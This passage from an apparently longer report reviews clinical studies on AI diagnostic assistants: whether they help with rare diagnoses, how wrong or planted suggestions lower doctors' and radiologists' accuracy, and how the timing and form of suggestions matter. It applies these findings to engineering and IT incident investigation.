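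A study comes closer to a real first meeting when the doctor has to draw out the findings. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, who answered only what the doctors asked. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and, in some of the consultations, displayed its suggestions. The doctors' final three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The tool therefore still helped when nobody had prepared the findings. But the doctors without it had no reference works, and at least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

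These experiments still have the first weakness, because their cases were deliberately hard. None of Microsoft's patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO would raise a false alarm. A tool that tends to suggest rare diseases will do well on a set of rare diseases. The results are good evidence that these tools can help once an investigator knows the usual explanations have failed, but only weak evidence that they help with a new, routine ticket.

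### Rare causes and undescribed causes

Books may describe a rare cause thoroughly, and a cause can go undescribed however often it occurs. A disease that affects one person in a million but has a page in a reference work is therefore not new to a language model, even if no doctor in the hospital has ever seen it.

RaDaR's training shows that a model can learn to recognize a disease from a written description of its symptoms, without real cases. Many rare diseases had few or no published cases, so the developers had GPT-4o invent patients from lists of typical symptoms in Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases. In a test on a smaller model, training on invented patients alone gave 39.1% accuracy, and training on real case reports alone gave 37.6%. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases remained outside RaDaR's training because nobody had recorded their symptoms in a usable form.

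In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) collected 150 cases of diseases that they could not match to Orphanet, a rare-disease database, often because the disease was recently described or poorly indexed. Answering from memory, GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first in 10.7% of the cases. The researchers' system, liteOdyssey, gives the same model access to medical databases and a written procedure for using them, and it ranked the right disease first in 60.7%.

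The procedure, which clinicians helped to revise, requires the model to build a case for and against each candidate disease and to search for recently described diseases if some symptoms remain unexplained. Before answering, the model must also compare its leading candidate with rarer diseases that fit the symptoms more specifically. Under a stricter scoring rule, the model scored 6.0% from memory, 30.7% with the databases and 60.7% with the full procedure, so the databases and the procedure contributed about equally to the improvement. The clinicians had developed the procedure on 43 diseases, and it worked almost as well on 679 others.

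The system helped far less with 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose illness ordinary investigation has not explained. It ranked the right disease first for 20.4% of them, compared with 16.7% for the model alone. Even these patients do not fully test whether the system can find undescribed causes, because the Network eventually diagnosed all of them. Patients who remain undiagnosed cannot be included because there is no known answer to score against.

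### What carries over to engineering and IT

The medical results apply most directly to faults that are unfamiliar to the team but documented somewhere. Widely used databases, operating systems and industrial controllers have manuals, error codes and public bug reports, which do for engineers roughly what Orphanet does for doctors. A tool that can search them may well suggest a cause that nobody on the team has seen. Similarly, the on-call engineers who tried ARGUS reported the largest savings on a messaging system they did not know.

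No one has yet described a fault in a company's own new code, but an AI tool may still be able to suggest the general mechanism behind it. AECL's engineers could not have read about the faulty counter in the Therac-25, but programmers already knew that counters can overflow. A list of possible causes that included overflow might have turned the engineers' attention to the software. However, overflow would have been one of many general mechanisms on the list, and someone would still have had to find the counter.

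Investigators can read how software works, which doctors can't fully do with a patient. An agent with access to the code, settings and recent changes can in principle work out an undocumented fault. The closest equivalent in medicine is a genetic test, which shows the doctor part of the patient's DNA. But public tests of IT agents mostly use familiar kinds of fault, so they are not evidence that agents can reliably find undocumented ones.

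Engineers could also write descriptions of failures that haven't happened, much like RaDaR's invented patients. A team can describe how a component would behave if its clock drifted or its disk filled, and add these descriptions to the records a tool searches. The tool can then treat some failures that had no description as rare ones. This cannot help with a failure that nobody has imagined, and imagining a type of failure may not be enough. The committee that investigated the Comet had considered fatigue but looked for it in the wrong part of the aircraft.

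A wider list also takes longer to check. Suppose that 20 of a team's 1,000 incidents have causes its engineers would not think of, and that a tool finds four of these, about the gain AMIE gave doctors. If the tool adds one unusual possible cause to every incident and each takes ten minutes to rule out, the team spends about 167 hours, or 42 hours for each extra cause it finds. When most incidents are minor, the wider list is worth having only if the agent can do most of the checking itself.

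## What a wrong suggestion does to the investigator's judgement

A wrong suggestion wastes the ten minutes it takes to rule out, and it does further harm if it also makes the investigator less likely to find the true cause. Researchers have studied this effect mostly in doctors, either by planting errors in a tool's advice or by observing doctors when a real tool makes mistakes.

How harmful wrong advice looks depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors get 60% of cases right alone, 80% after right advice and 50% after wrong advice. The gap between right and wrong advice is 30 points, but only 10 of those points are harm from wrong advice. The other 20 are the benefit of right advice. Some of the best-known trials had no unaided group, so they measured only the larger gap.

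### Radiologists and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from clearly benign to highly suspicious of cancer. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a grade for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

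Radiologists at every level of experience graded mammograms less accurately when the suggestion was wrong, though accuracy fell least among the most experienced. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

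Nobody graded the mammograms without suggestions, so an unknown part of the 60-point drop among the inexperienced comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion. Sánchez also points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The high error rate could distort the result in either direction. People who notice that a tool is wrong three times in ten should start to distrust it, but they have little reason to check one that is wrong once in a hundred.

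*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a smaller experiment that did include an unaided reading. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI, which had flagged some harmless variations in the arteries as aneurysms. Without the AI, inexperienced readers rated the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the false alarms on the screen, they did so in only seven. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The last result is encouraging, but it probably comes from only three readers looking at ten scans each.

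A tool can also mislead by flagging nothing. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. Reading alone, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but with the AI the figure fell to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The study had few readers, and the researchers had chosen a set with unusually many AI errors, but the drop from unaided reading is large. The students in Skitka's flight simulation made the same kind of mistake when their aid failed to flag an event.

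The missed cancers are the closest parallel to a new failure, because a tool with no examples of a cause will usually leave it off the list. The investigator then has a wrong cause to consider and less reason to look where the real one is.

### A model that leans towards one diagnosis

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial most relevant to the worry about familiar causes. The researchers recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states and gave them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

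Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. A tool that blames a memory leak whenever memory use is high makes much the same mistake, because it infers the usual cause from one common feature.

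The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. Half of the clinicians also saw a picture of which part of the X-ray had influenced the prediction, but the biased model still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points.

The loss from biased predictions (11.3 points) was about four times the gain from ordinary ones (2.9 points), so the two would roughly cancel out if one prediction in five were biased. This is a rough guide, since a better model would presumably help by more than 2.9 points. But about a quarter of the incidents at Microsoft's email service were new. If a tool helped on the other three quarters only as much as the ordinary model did, and misled engineers on every new incident as badly as the biased one did, it would make them slightly worse overall.

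*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that found a similar pattern. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI advice.

Wrong suggestions from people have these effects too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. An on-call engineer who doesn't ask the tool may instead ask a senior colleague, whose hunch can also be wrong. But the tool may change how often investigators hear a wrong suggestion, and whether everyone in the company hears the same one.

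### Trained doctors who could ignore the advice

In those experiments, the advice appeared whether or not participants wanted it. Investigators at work can often ignore their tool, and their employers may hope that training will teach them when to do so. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

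The physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group anyone was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. Participating physicians averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors; after statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

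These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the errors did not lower scores in those cases, the adjusted gap in the other three cases was about 28 points. It was presumably larger among the physicians who had read the wrong recommendation.

Again there was no unaided group, so some of the gap comes from GPT-4o's unaltered advice helping the others. All the physicians had taken the course, as Sánchez notes, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm. But 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the tool were not enough to prevent that harm.

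### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

An investigator who gives the same wrong answer as the tool may have reached it independently. A misleading case can lead a doctor and a language model separately to the same wrong diagnosis. Some researchers still count every such match as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with breast-imaging residents, counts any answer that agrees with the AI's wrong suggestion and not with the correct one.

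The Spanish trial of a spoken consultation assistant shows how much we can exaggerate anchoring if we count every match with a wrong suggestion. The assistant made suggestions in all 260 consultations, but the doctors saw them in only 140. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of those 140, and the doctors put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of those 51 (57%). In the other 120 consultations, the hidden leading suggestion was wrong 47 times, and the doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own in 19 of those 47 (40%).

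Most of the apparent obedience to the tool would probably have happened without it. After adjustment, the difference was 17 points, with an uncertainty range from 3 points in the tool's favour to 37 against it. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the difference as a possible sign of overreliance, not proof.

Engineers and their tools are likely to make the same mistakes, since both are influenced by which causes are common. An engineer who already suspects a memory leak may take the tool's agreement as a second opinion, when both are relying on the same past incidents. To judge whether the agreement means anything, the engineer has to find out what evidence from this incident the tool used.

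The assistant's overall effect also depended on how hard the case was. It raised the share of doctors' lists that contained the right diagnosis by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases, but lowered it by about 8 in the easiest quarter. Doctors who did poorly without the assistant gained the most, while the strongest group showed no clear change.

These differences are partly an artefact, because the researchers defined difficulty by how doctors had done without the assistant. If those doctors did badly on a case by chance, the case looked hard and the assisted doctors seemed to improve on it. Still, the pattern fits reports from engineers who tried ARGUS and saved little time on alerts they already knew. It is also a reason not to show a tool's suggestions on routine incidents, where investigators have little to gain from them and can still be misled.

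### Changing one's mind and moving halfway

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured automation bias and anchoring separately in the same people. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of stained tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. One form of DNA sequencing requires at least 25%.

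The participants were 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience. They made estimates for 20 images alone and, two weeks later, for the same images with an AI prediction beside each one. The AI was a real cell-detection program that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias by counting the cases in which a participant's unaided estimate was on the correct side of 25% but moved to the wrong side after a wrong AI prediction. This happened in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or 7%. In another 29, a correct prediction moved a participant from the wrong side to the correct one. Following the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good in judging whether the value was above or below 25%, even though the estimates got closer to the truth on average.

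The 7% rate understates how often participants made this mistake when they could have, because it is a share of all the estimates. In many of those, the AI was right or the participant had been wrong from the start. An earlier review of medical decision support, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, found rates between 6% and 11%. The doctors who used diagnostic programs in the 1990s dropped a correct diagnosis from 117 of about 1,940 lists, which is also about 6%.

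The figure may also be too high because people asked to estimate the same image twice will not give exactly the same answer, and a small difference is enough to move an estimate near 25% to the other side of that threshold. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 mistakes and some of the 29 corrections may be ordinary variation.

To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts each participant's final estimate from their own earlier estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, with a weight of 0.44. If a pathologist first estimates 20% and the AI estimates 40%, the formula without its constant gives a final estimate of 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or about 29%. If the true figure is 22%, the pathologist has moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong one without believing the AI's estimate.

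A weight of 0.44 can be reasonable. If an adviser is independent and about as good as you are, moving halfway towards the advice is generally sensible, and people usually move only about 30% of the way. But the participants also moved towards the AI's bad predictions, though less far. An investigator who raises the probability of a suspected cause because a tool suggested it should therefore ask how often the tool is right about incidents like this one. For a new failure, the tool may be right much less often than it is on average.

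### Experience, time pressure and confidence

Experience protected people in each of the imaging studies that measured it, but by very different amounts. Rosbach and colleagues scored the pathologists' reliance on the AI from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it). The average was about 0.5, and each step up through four levels of experience lowered reliance by 0.06, so the least and most experienced would differ by about 0.18.

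This protection may not extend to new failures. A radiologist with 20 years' practice has seen thousands of mammograms and has a strong independent opinion about the next one. The same is true of an engineer with 20 years' practice when an outage is a common one, but the engineer has less to go on when the cause is new. Experience might still help more generally, for instance by making the engineer quicker to notice that an explanation leaves something out.

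For half of the images, a ten-second countdown ran while the participants made their estimates. They moved from the right side of 25% to the wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but there were too few mistakes to test this difference. The AI's weight in the final estimate also rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, almost equal to the participant's own. The AI still made the participants more accurate overall when they had to hurry.

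Studies outside medicine have found mixed effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting students' performance in which a time limit strengthened anchoring, one in which people relied less on automation when time was short, and a study of consumers' price judgements in which time pressure made no difference. A ten-second countdown also differs from an outage, where an engineer may face an hour of rising pressure but can still run queries.

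The pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 when they had the AI, and they relied on it more for the estimates they felt sure about, so feeling confident was no safeguard. Those who had been confident when working alone relied on it less, though that effect was weak. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) describes radiology residents who sometimes changed their confidence but not their rating after seeing an AI's output, mainly, they said, because they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. An investigator who has become surer of a cause should be able to name evidence for it other than the tool's agreement.

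### A chatbot that left no trace in the notes

These experiments used written cases, stored images or simulated patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effects in real clinics and did not find them. Their trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment, and it wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other third, the specialist saw only age and sex.

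Tao and colleagues then tested whether a program could tell from a specialist's notes if the patient had used the chatbot. The program did little better than chance, with an F1 of 0.57. The researchers also compared history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering and treatment plans, and found no significant difference in any of them. They regard these results as compelling evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's output.

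The trial was designed to discourage copying. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone, so they could not paste it into their notes, and they spent an average of 15 seconds on it. The report also listed evidence for and against each diagnosis. The doctors still took notice of it. Consultations were 29% shorter, and 72 of the 111 specialists called the chatbot useful for their decisions. Of those 72, 63 valued its suggested diagnoses.

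The result is good evidence against wholesale copying but little evidence about the effect of wrong suggestions, because the researchers planted no errors and had no independent diagnosis to compare with the doctors'. If the chatbot had misled specialists in 2% of consultations, a program that checked for a general difference between the two groups' notes could easily have missed it.

The chatbot's diagnosis agreed substantially with the doctor's in 66.7% of the cases that the researchers compared and disagreed in only a few percent. In most of the rest, the doctor had written no diagnosis. One would expect high agreement if most of the patients had familiar conditions that both doctor and chatbot recognised. The trial therefore shows that a tool can save time in routine work without visibly changing decisions, but it does not rule out harm in the rare cases where the tool is wrong.

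### Better on average, worse on new failures

A tool can raise the share of incidents that investigators solve overall while lowering the share of new failures they solve. In an invented example, a quarter of a company's incidents are new failures, and the tool names the right cause for 90% of familiar failures but only 20% of new ones. Investigators working alone solve 70% of familiar failures and 40% of new ones. After a right suggestion, they solve 90% and 80%, and after a wrong one, 50% and 20%. With the tool, they solve 72.5% of all incidents instead of 62.5%, but only 32% of new failures instead of 40%.

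Out of 1,000 incidents, 250 are new failures and 750 are familiar ones. The tool is right about 50 of the new failures, and investigators solve 40 of those. It is wrong about the other 200, and investigators solve 40 of those too. They therefore solve 80 new failures with the tool, compared with 100 without it. The same calculation for the familiar failures gives 645 solved with the tool and 525 without it.

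| | Familiar failures solved | New failures solved | All solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators alone | 525 of 750 (70%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 625 of 1,000 (62.5%) |
| Investigators with the tool | 645 of 750 (86%) | 80 of 250 (32%) | 725 of 1,000 (72.5%) |

With the tool, the company solves 120 more familiar failures and 20 fewer new ones. The tool is therefore worth having unless an unsolved new failure does more than six times as much harm as an unsolved familiar one. A manager who looks only at the last column would miss this condition. A new failure on a shop's website probably doesn't do that much harm, but an unexplained crash of an aircraft type might do far more.

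The team would be unlikely to notice the loss from its own experience. With 12 new failures a year, investigators would solve about five without the tool and about four with it, and a difference of one could easily be chance. The loss would not show in the overall average either, because with these numbers the tool improves the average as long as fewer than two thirds of all incidents are new.

Here a right suggestion adds 40 points and a wrong one takes away 20, so the tool must be right on at least a third of new failures to do no net harm. In general, the break-even accuracy is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so a tool whose wrong suggestions do little damage can be wrong often and still do no net harm.

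The result depends heavily on the assumed loss of 20 points. If investigators lost only 11.3 points to a wrong suggestion, as clinicians did with the biased model in Jabbour's trial, they would solve 39% of new failures with the tool, almost the same as the 40% they solve alone. If they lost 32 points, as in the study of missed cancers, they would solve about 22%. The trials make both losses believable but don't settle which is more realistic for incident investigators.

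Investigators would solve more failures if the tool sometimes answered "unknown", even if it identified no additional causes. Suppose it gave that answer for half of the 200 new failures it would otherwise get wrong, and investigators did as well on those as they do alone. They would solve 40 of those 100, 20 of the 100 that still had a wrong suggestion, and 40 of the 50 with a right one. The total of 100 is the same as they would solve unaided. This works only if they treat "unknown" as a reason to investigate. The breast-screening readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as an all-clear.

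The example also assumes that investigators keep their unaided skill. Sánchez describes a Polish study of endoscopists who had begun to use AI routinely to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, and changes in the mix of patients might explain the drop. If the effect is real and also occurs in investigators, a company that later compares their work with and without the tool could overestimate its benefit, because their unaided performance would have fallen.

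### On-call engineers and accident investigators

None of the trials of wrong advice described above tested on-call engineers or accident investigators. The closest evidence is indirect. Skitka's participants were students. The six engineers who tried ARGUS started from its diagnosis, but nobody deliberately gave them a wrong one to see what they would do.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for people who perform ultrasound scans, warns that the controlled experiments on imaging come from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. Nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan, so the guide's advice to them is an extrapolation. Applying the same results outside medicine, to a database outage, is a larger one.

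Expertise does not seem to make people immune, since experienced specialists followed wrong advice in their own field. The size of the effect is much less certain, because it probably depends on how hard the advice is to check. Liu and colleagues note that people defer to a tool more as its output becomes harder to verify. A radiologist has no quick way to test whether a mammogram should be rated 3 or 4, whereas an engineer told that a certificate has expired can look up its expiry date in a minute.

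Engineers can also see whether a fix works. If they reverse the wrong software update, the service usually stays down and they have to think again. The harm may then be an hour's delay, whereas a doctor in a trial would have been marked wrong. But restarting a server may clear the symptom for a week whatever the cause was, and the engineer may mistakenly take this as evidence that the tool was right.

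Accident investigators resemble the doctors more closely. They can't reverse a crash to see whether the explanation holds, and they may wait months for laboratory tests. But they usually have more time and more colleagues than a doctor with six cases in 75 minutes. It's hard to say whether the limited feedback or the extra time and help matters more, and medical trials can't show which does.

Wrong suggestions could do more harm outside the laboratory. Researchers choose where to plant errors, often in cases that participants could have solved alone. A tool that relies on past incidents errs most often on new failures, where investigators are least able to recognise that a suggestion is wrong.

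A company could run the missing trial without much equipment. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians 16 short written cases and asked for up to three diagnoses for each. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* adds that one group also had an AI's ten suggestions and that everyone had two minutes per case. Engineers could do the same with past incidents they had not worked on, though they would need more time and access to the original logs.

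Each engineer should see some incidents with a right suggestion, some with a wrong one and some with none, assigned at random. Without the incidents that have no suggestion, the company would repeat the main weakness of the mammography trial. Twelve engineers with 12 incidents each would give 48 answers in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 30 percentage points but probably not one of 20. Several companies would have to pool their results to measure an effect the size of Jabbour's.

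## When and how to show the suggestion

A team that uses a hypothesis generator has to decide when to show investigators its output and in what form. Common advice is that investigators should write down their own suspected causes first, so that they have something to check a wrong suggestion against. But people can also anchor on their own ideas, and not all experiments on the order favour writing them down first.

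### Writing down an answer first

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists marked which of 33 possible findings they saw in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with each image. The other eight had to enter their own answers before seeing the AI's, and could then change them.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who committed to an answer first. On findings where experts usually agree, and the right answer is most certain, radiologists who committed first were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw the flag from the start. When the AI was right, the two groups were 94% and 96% accurate, respectively.

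With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, committing first gains four points when the advice is wrong and loses two when it is right, so it helps overall only if the advice is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was correct on 94% of all findings. An incident tool could easily be wrong more than a third of the time on new failures and much less often on familiar ones, but an investigator doesn't know at the start which kind of failure caused the incident.

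The timing of the AI's flag made almost no difference for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists reported 67% of these flagged findings when they saw the flag immediately and 65% when they committed to a reading first. For less urgent findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. Perhaps they looked harder when more was at stake.

Committing to an answer first didn't noticeably slow the radiologists down, but it made them reluctant to change it. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, equal to about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. They should have changed more, because the AI was more accurate than they were. The doctors who used AMIE also stayed close to the lists they had written unaided.

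### Early lists and late lists

Unlike a radiologist, who has all the evidence from the start, most investigators have to collect it, and what they look for depends on what they already suspect. This is an argument for showing suggestions early. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested early suggestions with 297 family doctors in England. Each doctor diagnosed nine simulated patients online, requesting information that a researcher supplied by phone. In every case, a more common illness could explain some of the symptoms. For example, a patient with ovarian cancer could seem to have irritable bowel syndrome.

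One group worked without help. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The list had 17 entries on average, in random order, and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. A third group gave a diagnosis first, then saw which other diagnoses their questions had not ruled out, and could then ask more questions or change their diagnosis.

The unaided doctors were right in 63% of cases, those with the early list in 69%, and those with the late list in 65%. The gain from the early list is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain from the late list could easily be. The early list didn't lengthen the consultations, and the researchers found no sign that its benefit depended on the difficulty of the case or the doctor's experience.

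Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (2021). They gave 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practising doctors 16 written cases from the 1999 study of ILIAD and QMR. The tool was Isabel, a program that turns a few typed symptoms into a list of diagnoses. Everyone first listed possible diagnoses based only on the patient's basic details and main complaint. The early group then used Isabel before reading the rest of the case and revising their lists, while the late group used it afterwards.

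The final lists contained the right diagnosis in 25% of cases in the early group and 30% in the late group. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, predicted that early use would help most, but the published paper gives the opposite prediction for accuracy.

The trial had no group without Isabel, but the late group can stand in for one, because it read the whole case and revised its lists before using the program. At that point, 21% of its lists contained the right diagnosis. Compared with that figure, early use added about four percentage points, close to the six in Kostopoulou's trial. Late use added about nine, which disagrees with Kostopoulou's result for late lists, though some of the gain may come from looking at the case again.

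The results probably differ because a late list required different things of the doctors. In Kostopoulou's trial, they had already named a single diagnosis and had to give it up to benefit, whereas in the Isabel trial they only had to add a diagnosis to a list. Sibbald and colleagues also point out this difference. Isabel's late suggestions may also have been better, because participants could enter symptoms from the whole case.

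The Isabel trial may understate the effect of early suggestions, because everyone received the same case file and a suggestion could not lead them to different evidence. Nearly all the benefit of early suggestions went to students. With them, 24% of students' lists contained the right diagnosis, compared with 13% for students who had read the case without Isabel. Practising doctors scored 25% either way.

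Most incident investigators work more like Kostopoulou's family doctors, because they choose what to look at and usually have to act on one answer. But her early lists always contained the right diagnosis, so the trial can't show what an early list does when the true cause is missing from it, as it usually is with a new failure.

### When the tool sees the investigator's answer

Order also affects the tool. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) set up a version of GPT-4 to compare its own assessment with a doctor's, and had 70 American doctors use it on written cases. One group could use it from the start. The other group first worked with ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the tool for a second opinion.

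Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who consulted it second scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw its answer. The three-point difference between the groups could be chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The second opinion raised the score for these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

The second opinion was less independent than the researchers intended. They had told the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but in 48% of the second-opinion cases they checked, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the model had not seen a doctor's answer, this happened in only 3% of cases.

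*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published cases, with and without a clinician's list of possible diagnoses that left out the true one. The list made the models less likely to include the true diagnosis, by 5.4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, GPT-5 lost 10.4 without extended reasoning but only 1.7 to 4.4 with more of it, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the effect may now be smaller. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three models where the researchers tried it.

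An engineer who types "looks like the database again" into the incident channel could also anchor an agent that reads it. If the agent then blames the database, the team may mistake its answer for independent confirmation of the engineer's hunch. Investigators who list their suspected causes before seeing the tool's should therefore keep that list from the tool until it has produced its own. The diagnostic system for heavy vehicles similarly gives a reporter's suspicion to a separate analyst.

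### One cause, several causes or reasons

A tool can show a single cause or several, with or without reasons. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared these forms with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms:

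- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each
- a diagnosis with the step-by-step reasoning that led to it

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list of five by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, but the first of its five suggestions was right in only 65%. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three forms or wrong in all three, radiologists given five diagnoses scored 95.8% and those given step-by-step reasoning scored 94.0%. The researchers found no significant effect from the reasoning, but they acknowledge that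 this comparison leaves out the cases where the form of the advice mattered most.

Radiologists with the list of five were also the most likely to follow a wrong first suggestion. Their answer matched it 63% of the time when GPT-4's explanation was otherwise sound and 80% when the explanation was wrong too. With the other two forms, the figures were 25% to 31%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first of the five suggestions was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in only four. Some of the extra errors may have been tempting ones that radiologists would have made alone.

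This result should still worry anyone who expects a list of alternatives to prevent premature closure. The ranking is one possible explanation. Kostopoulou and her colleagues randomized the order of their list because they thought doctors might ignore whatever came last, and they showed it before the doctors had gathered any evidence. A list used that way reminds doctors what to check, while a ranked list that arrives with the evidence already weighed looks more like a single answer followed by four less likely ones.

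Reasons are most useful when the reader can check them. The pictures in Jabbour's trial gave clinicians no reasoning to check and did little to protect them from the model's bias. Step-by-step reasoning contains claims that a radiologist can compare with the scan. In IT, each step can point to a log entry or a query result.

People will read only so much during an outage. Four of the six engineers who tried ARGUS found its reports too dense. They wanted a one- or two-sentence summary at the top that they could read in ten seconds before deciding whether to continue. One engineer realised during the interview that they routinely scrolled past the opening sections to find the summary, then went back up.

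### Questions before accepting

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept a suggestion. One example is making investigators commit to their own hypothesis first. Another is showing advice only on request, but this can prevent overreliance mainly because people rarely use the advice. In a trial of Isabel cited by Kostopoulou and colleagues, junior doctors had to ask for its advice and did so only about 2% of the time.

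Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter measure with 214 people who were using AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to answer short questions about the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both kinds may have been useless or even harmful. But participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a team that chose between the two based on its engineers' preferences would probably choose the wrong one.

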